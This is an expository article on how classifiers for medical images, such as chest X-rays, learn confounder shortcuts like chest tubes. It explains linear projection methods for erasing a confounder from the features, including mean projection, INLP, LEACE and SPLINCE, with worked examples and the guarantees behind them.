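# Removing confounders from a classifier's features by projection, and testing whether it worked

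## Confounders, shortcuts and directions in a classifier's features

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a particular disease. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks. An optimisation procedure adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights until its scores agree with the diagnoses that come with a large set of example images. The procedure measures only this agreement, so if some other property of the images is correlated with the disease, the scores can come to depend on that property instead.

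A confounder is a property of the image or the patient that is associated with the disease label in the data but is not the sign of disease that the classifier should use. A decision rule that relies on a confounder, and fails where the association changes, is a shortcut. Some confounders are obvious. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, a study of retinal photographs, describes a pooled dataset in which the images of diabetic retinopathy came from a collection stored at a width of 1,024 pixels, and the images of the six other classes came from collections stored at 512. The rule "1,024 pixels wide means diabetic retinopathy" gave the right answer for 11,221 of 11,223 images without using any information about the retina.

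Projection is one remedy. It takes the numbers that a trained network computes from each image, estimates the direction in which they change with the confounder, and subtracts each image's component along that direction.

### From image to score

A classifier of the usual design has two parts, which Müller and Berens (2026) set out in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. An encoder $f$ turns the image $x$ into a list of $d$ numbers, the features (other names are embedding and representation):

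$$h = f(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d.$$

A linear classifier head then turns the features into a score,

$$s = w^\top h + b,$$

which means that it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A last function squeezes $s$ into a probability between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the images. For the encoders that He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of how to strip sensitive attributes from shared image features, $d$ is 768.

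The encoder holds nearly all of the weights, and its features usually contain information about far more than the diagnosis. The same 768 numbers may be enough for a fairly good guess at the patient's sex, the make of the scanner or whether the patient has a pacemaker. Researchers test for this by training a probe, a small model (often just another linear head) that predicts the confounder from the features.

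The standard metric for both heads and probes is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends heavily on which images are used as positives and which as negatives.

It also depends on where the images come from. Training data are the images the procedure uses to set the weights. Test data are images not used in training, but they usually come from the same source, ideally with no patient in both sets. External data come from a hospital or scanner that supplied no training images.

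### What a direction is

In a toy encoder with two features, images without some confounder might have average features $(1, 2)$ and images with it $(4, 3)$. The difference between the averages, $v = (3, 1)$, is a confounder direction, meaning a vector in feature space along which the features change with the confounder. Individual images scatter around the averages, but those with the confounder tend to lie further along $v$. Neither feature alone represents the confounder, because both change with it. In a real network with hundreds of features, the difference typically spreads over many of them.

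How much the direction affects the prediction depends on the head. If the features move by $t$ times $v$, the score changes by $t\,w^\top v$. When the features move from one average to the other, a head with weights $w = (1, 0)$ adds 3 to the score, and a head with weights $w = (1, -3)$ adds $3 - 3 = 0$. The confounder is equally visible in the features in both cases, but it changes only the first head's score.

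Directions capture only the effects of a confounder that shift the features along a direction. A confounder can also affect the features in a more complex pattern that no linear probe detects but a nonlinear probe may.

### The chest tube

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest tube (or chest drain) to let the air out. On an X-ray the tube is crisp and easy to recognise, whereas a small pneumothorax can be so faint that radiologists often miss it. The tube therefore predicts pneumothorax well in a hospital's archive, but it is nearly useless for diagnosis because patients who have one have already been diagnosed.

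Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) exposed the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They took a DenseNet-121 network that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's mistakes by eye, noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed tended to be those without a drain, and then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains. The classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. At a threshold that wrongly flagged half of the negative images, it caught 99% of the pneumothoraces with a drain and 85% of those without. Drains were present in 80% of the test set's pneumothoraces, so the overall AUROC mostly described patients whose treatment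 had already begun.

ChestX-ray14 takes its disease labels from radiology reports by automatic text processing, and it came without drain labels. CANDID-PTX is better suited to careful measurement. Feng, Azzollini and colleagues (2025), in the dataset card for *Curation of the CANDID-PTX Dataset with Free-Text Reports*, describe how they started from 295,613 chest radiographs taken at Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand between January 2010 and April 2020, and kept frontal images of patients over 16. Specialists and trainees outlined each pneumothorax, acute rib fracture and chest tube on the images themselves. The final set holds 19,237 radiographs. He and colleagues count 3,196 with a pneumothorax, 1,423 with a chest tube and 1,253 with both, and subtraction gives the rest:

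| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube | 1,253 | 170 | 1,423 |
| No chest tube | 1,943 | 15,871 | 17,814 |
| All | 3,196 | 16,041 | 19,237 |

Pneumothorax is present in 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube (88%) and in 1,943 of the 17,814 without one (11%). The association is strong but far from perfect. Conversely, a tube is present in 39% of the images with pneumothorax and in 1% of the images without it.

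On CANDID-PTX, a classifier that flagged pneumothorax based solely on the presence of a chest tube would be right in 88% of its alarms. Its AUROC for pneumothorax would be about 0.69, well above chance. But it would miss all 1,943 pneumothoraces without a tube, which are the cases where a doctor could learn something new from an alarm.

### Encoded, used, harmful

Discussions of shortcuts tend to conflate three claims about a confounder, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the features encode the confounder, meaning that they carry information about it. The second is that the classifier uses it, meaning that the score would change if the confounder changed and everything else stayed the same. The third is that this use does harm, meaning that some patients or hospitals get worse predictions than they would from a classifier without the shortcut. The toy heads above show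 why encoding does not imply use. Use does not imply harm everywhere either, because relying slightly on tubes can raise the overall AUROC where tubes and pneumothorax occur together exactly as they did in training.

The natural evidence for encoding is a probe, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a hint of encoding without one. They ran a simple clustering algorithm on the classifier's features for the pneumothorax images in the test set and picked out a pair of clusters with very different error rates. Drains were present in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. Since every image showed a pneumothorax, the disease label cannot explain the split, though the size of the pneumothorax might explain part of it. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) plotted a similar model's features in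 two dimensions, and the pneumothorax images with and without drains largely overlapped. That is weak evidence against encoding, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can easily hide a direction.

A probe can predict a confounder from an encoder's features better than chance even if the encoder doesn't respond to the confounder. In CANDID-PTX, images with a tube show pneumothorax 77 percentage points more often than images without one. An encoder that responded to the collapsed lung but not to the tube would therefore still produce features that differ, on average, between the two groups. A probe for the tube would beat guessing on these features, but the "tube direction" would be a pneumothorax direction. In practice, the estimated direction is likely to be a mixture of the two, which causes much of the trouble with projecting it out.

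Evidence that a classifier uses a confounder has to come from its scores. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a classifier's confidence in pneumothorax was consistently higher in images with a drain, both in patients with pneumothorax and in those without it. In patients without pneumothorax, more visible disease can't explain the higher scores, so they have to come from the drain or something associated with it. Patients with drains are often sicker, for example, and many have their X-rays taken in bed. Comparing different patients can't fully separate the drain's effect from the effects of these other differences. Changing the drain within the same image comes closer.

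The usual evidence that a shortcut causes harm is a gap in AUROC between images with and without drains. The classifier's AUROC was 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without them. This shows that it served untreated patients worse, but not that the shortcut caused all of the difference. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, which may exaggerate the gap. A classifier that ignored drains would probably also have done worse on the images without them.

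Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained new models on CheXpert, another large public collection of chest X-rays, and repeated the comparison. They tested each model on 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without it, none of which had a drain. With 24,000 training images, the average AUROC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax images had drains, 0.77 when none did and 0.81 when half did. A model that detected only drains would have scored 1.0, 0.5 and 0.75. The trained models clearly detected some disease, since they scored well above 0.5 without drains. On external data from ChestX-ray14, the scores fell to 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without, which about doubled the gap.

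*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* reports a much smaller gap. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a linear head for pneumothorax on the fixed features of MedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images and text. On ChestX-ray14, the AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is not comparable to the earlier one, because the test set also divides the images without pneumothorax by drain status, so each AUROC measures ranking among images that all have a drain or all lack one. A classifier that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap. We can therefore infer little from the small gap about how much the classifier relies on drains, although the 0.812 does show that it can detect pneumothorax when no drain is present.

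A confounder does not always harm a classifier's performance. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* tested a commercial chest X-ray network on several subgroups, including patients with a drain. The network performed no worse in any of them than in the whole test set, where the AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981. This result does not show whether the network's features encode the drain, though they may well do so.

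### Why projection appeals

Most remedies for shortcuts act before or during training. Müller and Berens list many, including resampling the data until the confounder and the disease are no longer correlated, masking the offending part of each image, and training the encoder against an adversary that tries to predict the confounder from its features. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* used a more laborious remedy, marking the edge of the lung on the training images where it has come away from the chest wall, so that training would focus on the disease itself. All of these remedies require access to the training images and retraining, and some also require many hours of a radiologist's time. A hospital that has bought or downloaded a trained network may lack all three.

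Projection requires much less, because the encoder stays unchanged and the developer needs no new images if the existing ones have suitable labels. The developer runs those images through the encoder once, estimates the confounder direction from their features, and then applies the same small correction to every image's features. The classifier head can stay fixed, or the developer can retrain it on the corrected features, which takes little compute because the head is so small. He et al. note that, once fitted, this type of correction needs no disease label for a new image, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of features.

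Projection requires a set of images with reliable labels for the confounder, which can be hard to find. For the ChestX-ray14 images without pneumothorax, Pedersen and colleagues had to use drain labels generated by another network. According to those labels, nearly half of the test images without pneumothorax showed a drain, compared with 1% in CANDID-PTX. When the researchers inspected a few images by eye, they found drains in some that were labelled as having none.

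## How a confounder's direction is estimated and projected out

Once a set of images has labels for the confounder, the developer must choose a direction and decide how much to subtract along it. Most methods for doing this come from research on text, where the aim was usually to remove gender from the vectors that represent words. They work unmodified on a chest X-ray classifier because they need only feature vectors and labels.

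### One projection in numbers

Suppose an image has features $h = (3, 1)$ and the confounder direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1 because $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. The component of $h$ along $v$ is the inner product $v^\top h = 3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. Subtracting $2.6v = (1.56, 2.08)$ from $h$ leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$, whose component along $v$ is $0.864 - 0.864 = 0$.

For any feature vector $h$ and any direction $v$ of length 1, the same calculation is

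$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v = (I - vv^\top)\,h = Ph.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, $vv^\top$ is the matrix that extracts the component along $v$, and $P$ is the projection matrix. Applying $P$ a second time changes nothing. The projection is orthogonal because $h'$ is the closest point to $h$ among all points with no component along $v$. To remove several directions at once, the developer uses $P = I - VV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the directions to remove, at right angles to each other and each of length 1.

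If the classifier head is linear and stays fixed, projecting the features is equivalent to editing the head. The score becomes $w^\top P h + b$, which equals $(Pw)^\top h + b$, so the developer could leave the features alone and remove the component of the head's weights $w$ along $v$. A retrained head can behave quite differently, because training can change the weights on everything that remains in the features.

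### Two ways to estimate the direction

The simplest estimate is the difference of group means, $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, where $\mu_1$ is the average of the features over images with the confounder and $\mu_0$ is the average over images without it. In the earlier toy encoder, these averages are $(4, 3)$ and $(1, 2)$. Dividing $\delta$ by its length and projecting it out moves both averages to $(-0.5, 1.5)$. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed this method as mean projection. The method has no settings to tune, but a few extreme images can shift an average a lot. The paper also offers a version based on medians, which takes longer to compute.

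The other common way to estimate the direction is to train a linear probe, typically a logistic regression or a support vector machine (SVM, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest margin). The probe's weight vector, divided by its length, is the estimated direction. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally call this a concept activation vector.

The two estimates can differ a lot when features are correlated. Suppose that a chest tube adds 1 to the first of two features, on average, and nothing to the second, so that $\delta = (1, 0)$. Suppose also that the exposure of the X-ray pushes both features up or down together, so that among images with the same tube status, each feature has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. A good classifier for the tube will still use the second feature, because subtracting half of it from the first cancels some of the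 noise due to exposure. The best linear weights are proportional to $(1, -0.5)$, which is about 27 degrees away from $\delta$.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) proved in *Navigating Neural Space* that correlated noise tilts the weights of logistic regressions and SVMs in this way. They also showed that the weights move in the wrong direction when a feature's units change. Multiplying one feature by 1,000 makes the difference between the groups in that feature 1,000 times larger, but an unpenalised logistic regression then gives the feature a weight 1,000 times smaller.

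Their alternative, the pattern-based concept vector, turns the regression around. A classifier predicts the confounder from all the features together. The pattern comes from predicting each feature separately from the confounder, which gives

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)},$$

where $z$ is the confounder label, 1 for images with the confounder and 0 for the rest. Each entry of $v$ is the slope of one feature against $z$. For a binary label, as Pahde and colleagues prove, $v$ is exactly $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, so the pattern-based vector and the direction used by mean projection are the same thing. The regression form is more general, since $z$ could also be a continuous quantity such as the patient's age.

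Classifier weights still separate the groups better than the pattern does, and Pahde and colleagues recommend them for deciding whether a particular image contains the confounder. But a probe's high AUROC is no reason to prefer its weights for projection. The direction projected out has to match how the confounder changes the features, and the weights also reflect whatever helps to cancel noise.

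### Repeating the classifier step

Projecting out a classifier's weights once usually leaves some of the confounder behind. In the tube example, removing the direction $(1, -0.5)$ shrinks the difference between the group averages from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.2, 0.4)$. If the scatter within each group follows a bell curve, the best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.79 before the projection, and a new probe trained afterwards still reaches 0.61.

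Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, deals with this by repetition. The null space of a linear classifier is the set of feature vectors for which the weighted sum of the features is zero. The method starts with $P_0 = I$ and repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights $\theta_i$, to predict the confounder from the projected features $P_i h$.
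2. Project onto the null space of this classifier as well, by setting $P_{i+1} = P_i\left(I - \dfrac{\theta_i\theta_i^\top}{\theta_i^\top\theta_i}\right)$.

The rounds end when a newly trained classifier predicts the confounder no better than always guessing the more common group would. Each round removes one direction for a binary confounder, so $n$ rounds leave at most $d - n$ of the original $d$ dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues then freeze the encoder and retrain the head on the projected features, since the old head was trained on features that had not been projected.

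The stopping rule works better when the groups are similar in size, and images with chest tubes are much rarer than images without them. In CANDID-PTX, always guessing "no tube" is right for 93% of the images. A probe could rank images with tubes well above the others and still fail to beat that accuracy, and the procedure would then stop too early. Balancing the groups before fitting, or stopping on AUROC instead of accuracy, would avoid this.

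INLP can also remove too much. In the tube example, the second round removes the only remaining dimension, leaving every image at $(0, 0)$. Mean projection would have equalised the averages by removing only the first feature. The word-vector experiments in *Null It Out* took 35 rounds to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, and Ravfogel and colleagues inferred that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* repeated the gender experiments with a single projection, which gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and changed the similarities between words less. INLP did better on one test of stereotyped word associations, but most of its effects on such tests appeared only after linear classifiers could no longer predict gender. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how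 many directions a confounder occupies, because it depends on how far the direction of each round's classifier weights is from the difference in means.

Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) looks for all the directions at once. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set it up as a game between a predictor and a projection:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\left(z_n,\ \theta^\top P h_n\right).$$

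The sum runs over $N$ images with features $h_n$ and confounder labels $z_n$. The loss $\ell$ is large when the prediction from $\theta^\top P h_n$ is poor, and $\mathcal{P}_k$ is the set of orthogonal projections that remove $k$ directions. Training adjusts the predictor's weights $\theta$ to minimize the loss and the projection $P$ to maximize it. The developer sets $k$ in advance, and the recommended value is the smallest at which the loss reaches its maximum.

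Projection matrices are awkward to optimise because a weighted average of them is generally not a projection. RLACE therefore relaxes the problem by allowing $P$ to be any such average. These averages are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of dimensions to keep. An eigenvalue strictly between 0 and 1 shrinks a direction without removing it. The algorithm alternates between a small update to the predictor that lowers its loss and a small update to $P$ that raises it. After each pair of updates, it replaces $P$ with the nearest permitted matrix.

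When the loss is the squared error, the best single direction can be computed without a search. The RLACE paper proves that it is the covariance between the features and the label. With centred features and a binary confounder, this is again the difference of means. Under the same loss, INLP would first choose the vector of regression weights, which is generally a different direction. The paper uses this to prove that INLP can remove more directions than necessary.

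### Changing the features as little as possible

Even mean projection changes the features more than it has to. To stop linear probes, it is enough that the two groups have the same average features. A projection that achieves this by removing one direction has the form

$$h' = h - \frac{q^\top (h - \mu)}{q^\top \delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all images and $q$ is a vector of $d$ numbers that the developer is free to choose, as long as it is not at right angles to $\delta$. The difference of means $\delta$ sets the line along which each image moves, and $q$ determines how far it moves. With $q = \delta$ the formula is mean projection, plus a constant that keeps the overall average in place.

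*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, derives the choice of $q$ that changes the features least in average squared distance. For a binary confounder, this is $q = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Up to a constant factor, these are the weights of a least-squares linear classifier for the confounder. LEACE thus subtracts along the difference of means, using the classifier weights to determine how much to subtract.

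In the tube example, LEACE changes the features less than mean projection does. Suppose half of the images have a tube and the group averages are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, so that $\mu = (0.5, 0)$. Mean projection sets the first feature of every image to 0.5, so it moves an image at $(3, 1)$ to $(0.5, 1)$. LEACE moves the same image to $(1, 1)$. The image's second feature is 1 above its average, which suggests a high exposure, and a high exposure alone would raise the first feature by about 0.5, so LEACE keeps that increase. Over all images, the average squared change is 1.25 for mean projection and 1.00 for LEACE.

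The paper writes the method in a more general form that also covers confounders with several categories:

$$h' = h - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{hz}} W\,(h - \mu).$$

LEACE computes the subtracted term in three steps. It first multiplies the centred features by $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$, which whitens them, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. The matrix $P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}$ then projects the whitened features onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{hz}$, where $\Sigma_{hz}$ is the covariance between features and confounder. Finally, multiplying by $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when some features are redundant. LEACE removes at most one direction for a binary confounder, as He and colleagues note, and up to four for a confounder with five possible values, such as the hospital.

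The result is generally an oblique projection, meaning that it doesn't move features at right angles to the space they land in. LEACE can make smaller changes than an orthogonal projection because the developer doesn't need the features to land in any particular space, whereas earlier work had assumed that orthogonal projections were best because they lead to the nearest point in a given space. However, LEACE requires an estimate of the covariance matrix. For 768 features, that matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, while the difference of means has only 768.

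### Moving images to an artefact-free reference

Mean projection, INLP, RLACE and LEACE treat the two groups symmetrically. A developer who wants to keep a trained classifier's head may prefer corrected images to resemble images without the confounder, because the head already handles those well. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, with a method called projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC). An artefact, in their terms, is a visible confounder such as a sticking plaster next to a mole. The correction is

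$$h' = h - vv^\top (h - m_0),$$

where $v$ is the artefact's direction, of length 1, and $m_0$ is the average of the images without the artefact. Every image keeps its position in all directions at right angles to $v$. Its position along $v$ becomes that of the average artefact-free image. In the tube example, with $v = (1, 0)$ and $m_0 = (0, 0)$, an image at $(3, 1)$ moves to $(0, 1)$.

The original P-ClArC took $v$ from an SVM. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) used pattern-based vectors instead. P-ClArC needs no retraining, and the correction can be applied at an intermediate layer, with all later layers acting as the head. For a linear head, changing $m_0$ shifts every score by the same constant, so it affects which images pass a fixed threshold but not the AUROC. When the head has several nonlinear layers, the choice of $m_0$ can matter more.

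P-ClArC makes what Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption, that everything else the network represents is orthogonal to $v$. If this holds, artefact-free images hardly vary along $v$ and the correction leaves them nearly unchanged; otherwise, it alters them too. In the example, a tube-free image at $(-1, 1)$ also moves to $(0, 1)$ and loses whatever its first feature contained about the exposure or the disease.

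Bareeva and colleagues found that artefact directions in their networks correlated strongly with the directions of other concepts. Their reactive variant therefore applies the correction only under a condition, such as when the classifier predicts a class linked to the artefact or when a separate detector finds the artefact in the image. For chest tubes, an X-ray without a tube would then pass through untouched, provided the detector was right. They also give a formula for several artefacts at once,

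$$h' = h - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top (h - m_0),$$

in which the columns of $V$ are the artefact directions and $m_0$ is the average of images that have none of the artefacts. The factor $(V^\top V)^{-1}$ corrects for directions that are not at right angles to each other. It prevents the formula from subtracting twice the part that, say, a plaster and a skin marker have in common.

### Subtracting the confounder's fitted effect

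*Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) brought a method from ordinary regression to chest X-ray features. The developer stacks the features of all $N$ images as the rows of a matrix $H$ and their confounder values as the rows of a matrix $Z$. A linear regression then predicts each feature from the confounders, and the corrected features are what the regression fails to explain:

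$$H' = H - Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top H.$$

Several confounders can enter the regression together, including continuous ones such as age.

With a single binary confounder and a constant in the regression, orthogonalisation subtracts $\delta$ from the features of each image that has the confounder and nothing from the others, apart from a shift common to all images. In the tube example, an image at $(3, 1)$ moves to $(2, 1)$ if it shows a tube and stays at $(3, 1)$ if it doesn't. Orthogonalisation does not flatten the features along any direction, so all the variation within each group remains, including any disease information that lies along $\delta$.

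A drawback of this correction is that it needs the confounder's value for every new image. A patient's age is usually on record, and the scanner's make is often stored in the image file. Chest tubes are harder, because a person or another program would have to check each X-ray for a tube before the classifier could score it. If a tube is missed, the image keeps the full shift, and the classifier would score it as it did before the correction.

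### Using the disease label as well

All of these estimates mix the confounder with the disease when the two are associated. Suppose that a tube shifts the features by a vector $t$, that a pneumothorax shifts them by a vector $e$, and that the two effects simply add up. With the gap of 77 percentage points in pneumothorax between the tube groups of CANDID-PTX, the difference between the group averages is

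$$\delta = t + 0.77\,e.$$

The supposed tube direction includes more than three quarters of the disease's effect. If the tube's effect is $t = (1, 0)$ and the disease's effect is $e = (0, 1)$, mean projection shortens the disease's effect to 79% of its original length. It also leaves the tube's effect at 61% of its original length, now pointing in the opposite direction to the disease's effect. The two groups have the same average only because this leftover tube effect offsets the effect of their different rates of pneumothorax.

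One remedy is to estimate the direction among images with the same disease label. For chest tubes, that could mean comparing pneumothorax images with and without a tube. Under the additive assumption, the difference between their averages is $t$. *Null It Out* contains a similar version of INLP, which trains each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen class of the main task. Task-conditional LEACE, from He and colleagues, extends the idea to LEACE. But a yes-or-no disease label may not be enough, because if patients with tubes had larger pneumothoraces to begin with, the difference within the pneumothorax group still partly reflects disease severity.

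*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) introduces joint subspace estimation (JSE), which fits a confounder direction and a disease direction together. JSE trains two logistic regressions on the same features, one for the confounder label $z$ with weights $w_z$ and one for the disease label $y$ with weights $w_y$. It minimises the sum of their losses under the constraint that the weight vectors are at right angles, $w_z^\top w_y = 0$. The constraint discourages the confounder classifier from using the disease direction, because the disease classifier could not then use it and its loss would rise.

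A single pair of directions may not separate the two completely, so JSE runs two nested loops:

1. The inner loop fits the pair of regressions. If $w_y$ passes a test as a real disease direction, the algorithm projects it out and fits a new pair. This continues until no further disease direction passes, at which point $w_z$ is at right angles to every disease direction found.
2. The outer loop then tests $w_z$. If it passes as a real confounder direction, the algorithm adds it to the list, projects all the listed confounder directions out of the original features, and starts the inner loop again. If it fails, the search is over.

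A confounder direction has to pass two tests. The features' component along it must predict the confounder better than a constant guess does, and better than it predicts the disease. INLP already included the first test. The second is new, and stops the search from selecting disease directions once the confounder's own directions have run out. Both tests compare losses with a $t$-statistic, using a weighted average over the four combinations of confounder and disease. The smallest combination in CANDID-PTX, tube without pneumothorax, has only 170 images, so the tests would be rather noisy there. After the search, the developer projects out the listed confounder directions and retrains the head.

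Holstege and colleagues illustrate the difference on artificial data with 20 features, one of which determines the confounder and another the main task, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. JSE found a single confounder direction and left the rest alone. INLP removed mixtures of the two directions, which also removed the information about the main task. These data somewhat favor JSE because the two directions are at right angles by design, which may not be true in a trained network. Holstege and colleagues argue that a network has many features, so it should have room for directions that are informative about each label and also perpendicular. Where the tube and the disease overlap, JSE has to leave part of the tube's effect in place.

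SPLINCE (also spelled SPLICE) does not make that compromise. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, start from LEACE and add a second constraint. The projection matrix $P$ must satisfy

$$P\,\Sigma_{hz} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\,\Sigma_{hy} = \Sigma_{hy}.$$

The first equation removes all covariance between the features and the confounder, as LEACE does. The second keeps the covariance between the features and the disease label, $\Sigma_{hy}$, exactly as it was. Among all matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE takes the one that changes the features least:

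$$P = W^{+}V(U^\top V)^{-1}U^\top W.$$

$W$ is the whitening matrix from LEACE. The columns of $U$ span the directions LEACE keeps, which are those perpendicular to the confounder's whitened covariance. The columns of $V$ span the disease's whitened covariance and every direction perpendicular to both covariances.

With a binary confounder and a binary disease label, this fits the one-direction formula given earlier for LEACE. SPLINCE moves images along the same line $\delta$, but with

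$$q = \Sigma^{-1}(\delta - \kappa\,\delta_y),$$

where $\delta_y$ is the difference between the average features of images with and without the disease, and the number $\kappa$ is such that $q^\top \delta_y = 0$. The amount subtracted then no longer depends on the position along $\delta_y$. No such projection exists if $\delta$ and $\delta_y$ are parallel, since nothing can remove a direction and also keep it.

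SPLINCE's second constraint preserves all of $\delta_y$, which includes some tube signal as well as the disease signal. In CANDID-PTX, tubes are 38 percentage points more frequent with pneumothorax than without it, so $\delta_y = e + 0.38\,t$ under the additive assumption.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that if the developer retrains a linear head without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), all projections that remove the same direction lead to identical predictions, whatever the choice of $q$. In the tube example, mean projection turns an image $(h_1, h_2)$ into $(0.5, h_2)$ and LEACE turns it into $(0.5 + 0.5h_2, h_2)$. Both results depend only on $h_2$, so a new head can extract the same information from either. SPLINCE can only outperform LEACE or mean projection when the head stays fixed or is retrained with a penalty. A developer who plans to retrain the head without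 a penalty therefore only needs to choose which direction to remove.

### Which methods are still in use

Of the methods described here, only SPLINCE and task-conditional LEACE are from 2025 or later. LEACE has become the usual point of comparison. He and colleagues (2026) use it as their main eraser on chest X-rays and also evaluate orthogonalisation. Holstege and colleagues compared SPLINCE with LEACE and with spectral attribute removal, which is the same as mean projection when the confounder is binary. They left out INLP and RLACE, saying that LEACE and spectral attribute removal had already outperformed both. INLP and RLACE are now mostly reference points for theory. For example, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives RLACE's objective as a special case of a broader framework. P-ClArC was the baseline for its reactive variant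 in 2024.

The table assumes a binary confounder. Its second column lists only the labels needed to fit the removal. Retraining a head always requires disease labels as well.

| Method | Labels needed | Directions removed | Head | Needed for a new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | Confounder | 1 | Fixed or retrained | Features |
| INLP | Confounder (and disease, for the within-class version) | 1 per round | Retrained | Features |
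| RLACE | Confounder | $k$, set in advance | Usually retrained | Features |
| LEACE | Confounder | 1 | Fixed or retrained | Features |
| P-ClArC | Confounder | 1 per artefact | Fixed | Features (the reactive variant also needs the predicted class or an artefact detector) |
| Orthogonalisation | Confounder | None; shifts each image by the fitted effect | Usually retrained | Features and the confounder's value |
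| JSE | Confounder and disease | As many as pass the tests | Retrained | Features |
| SPLINCE | Confounder and disease | 1 | Fixed, or retrained with a penalty | Features |

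## What the mathematics guarantees, and under which assumptions

Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all give images with and without the confounder the same average features. *LEACE* proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient to stop linear predictors from guessing the confounder, even though two groups with the same average can still differ a lot.

### Equal averages and linear predictors

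A linear predictor predicts the confounder $z$ from a weighted sum of the features, $w^\top h + b$. A constant predictor gives every image the same prediction. Linear guardedness means that, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error, the logistic loss and the hinge loss used to train SVMs are all convex.

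For a binary confounder, with group averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, the theorem is

$$\text{linear guardedness} \iff \mu_1 = \mu_0 \iff \mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = 0.$$

If the confounder has several values, such as five hospitals, all the group averages have to coincide.

Equal averages are enough because no linear predictor can then do better than the best constant guess. Suppose we replace each image's prediction with the average prediction in its group. This cannot raise the average loss, because the loss is convex. The predictor is linear, so the average prediction in a group is the prediction for the group's average features, which is $w^\top\mu_1 + b$ for one group and $w^\top\mu_0 + b$ for the other. If the averages are equal, these are the same number, so the replacement is a constant guess whose average loss is no higher than the original predictor's.

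For the converse, start from the best constant guess under the logistic loss, which gives every image the probability $p$, the share of images with the confounder. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$-\mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = -p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If the averages $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ differ, moving the weights slightly along $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant guess.

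By the theorem, a correction of the form $h' = Ph + c$ achieves linear guardedness if and only if $P\delta = 0$. Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE satisfy this condition by construction. P-ClArC satisfies it if its direction is the pattern-based vector, but usually not if it is the weight vector of an SVM. INLP satisfies it once the span of the directions it has removed contains $\delta$. JSE generally does not satisfy it, which Holstege and colleagues describe as a tradeoff for keeping more information about the main task.

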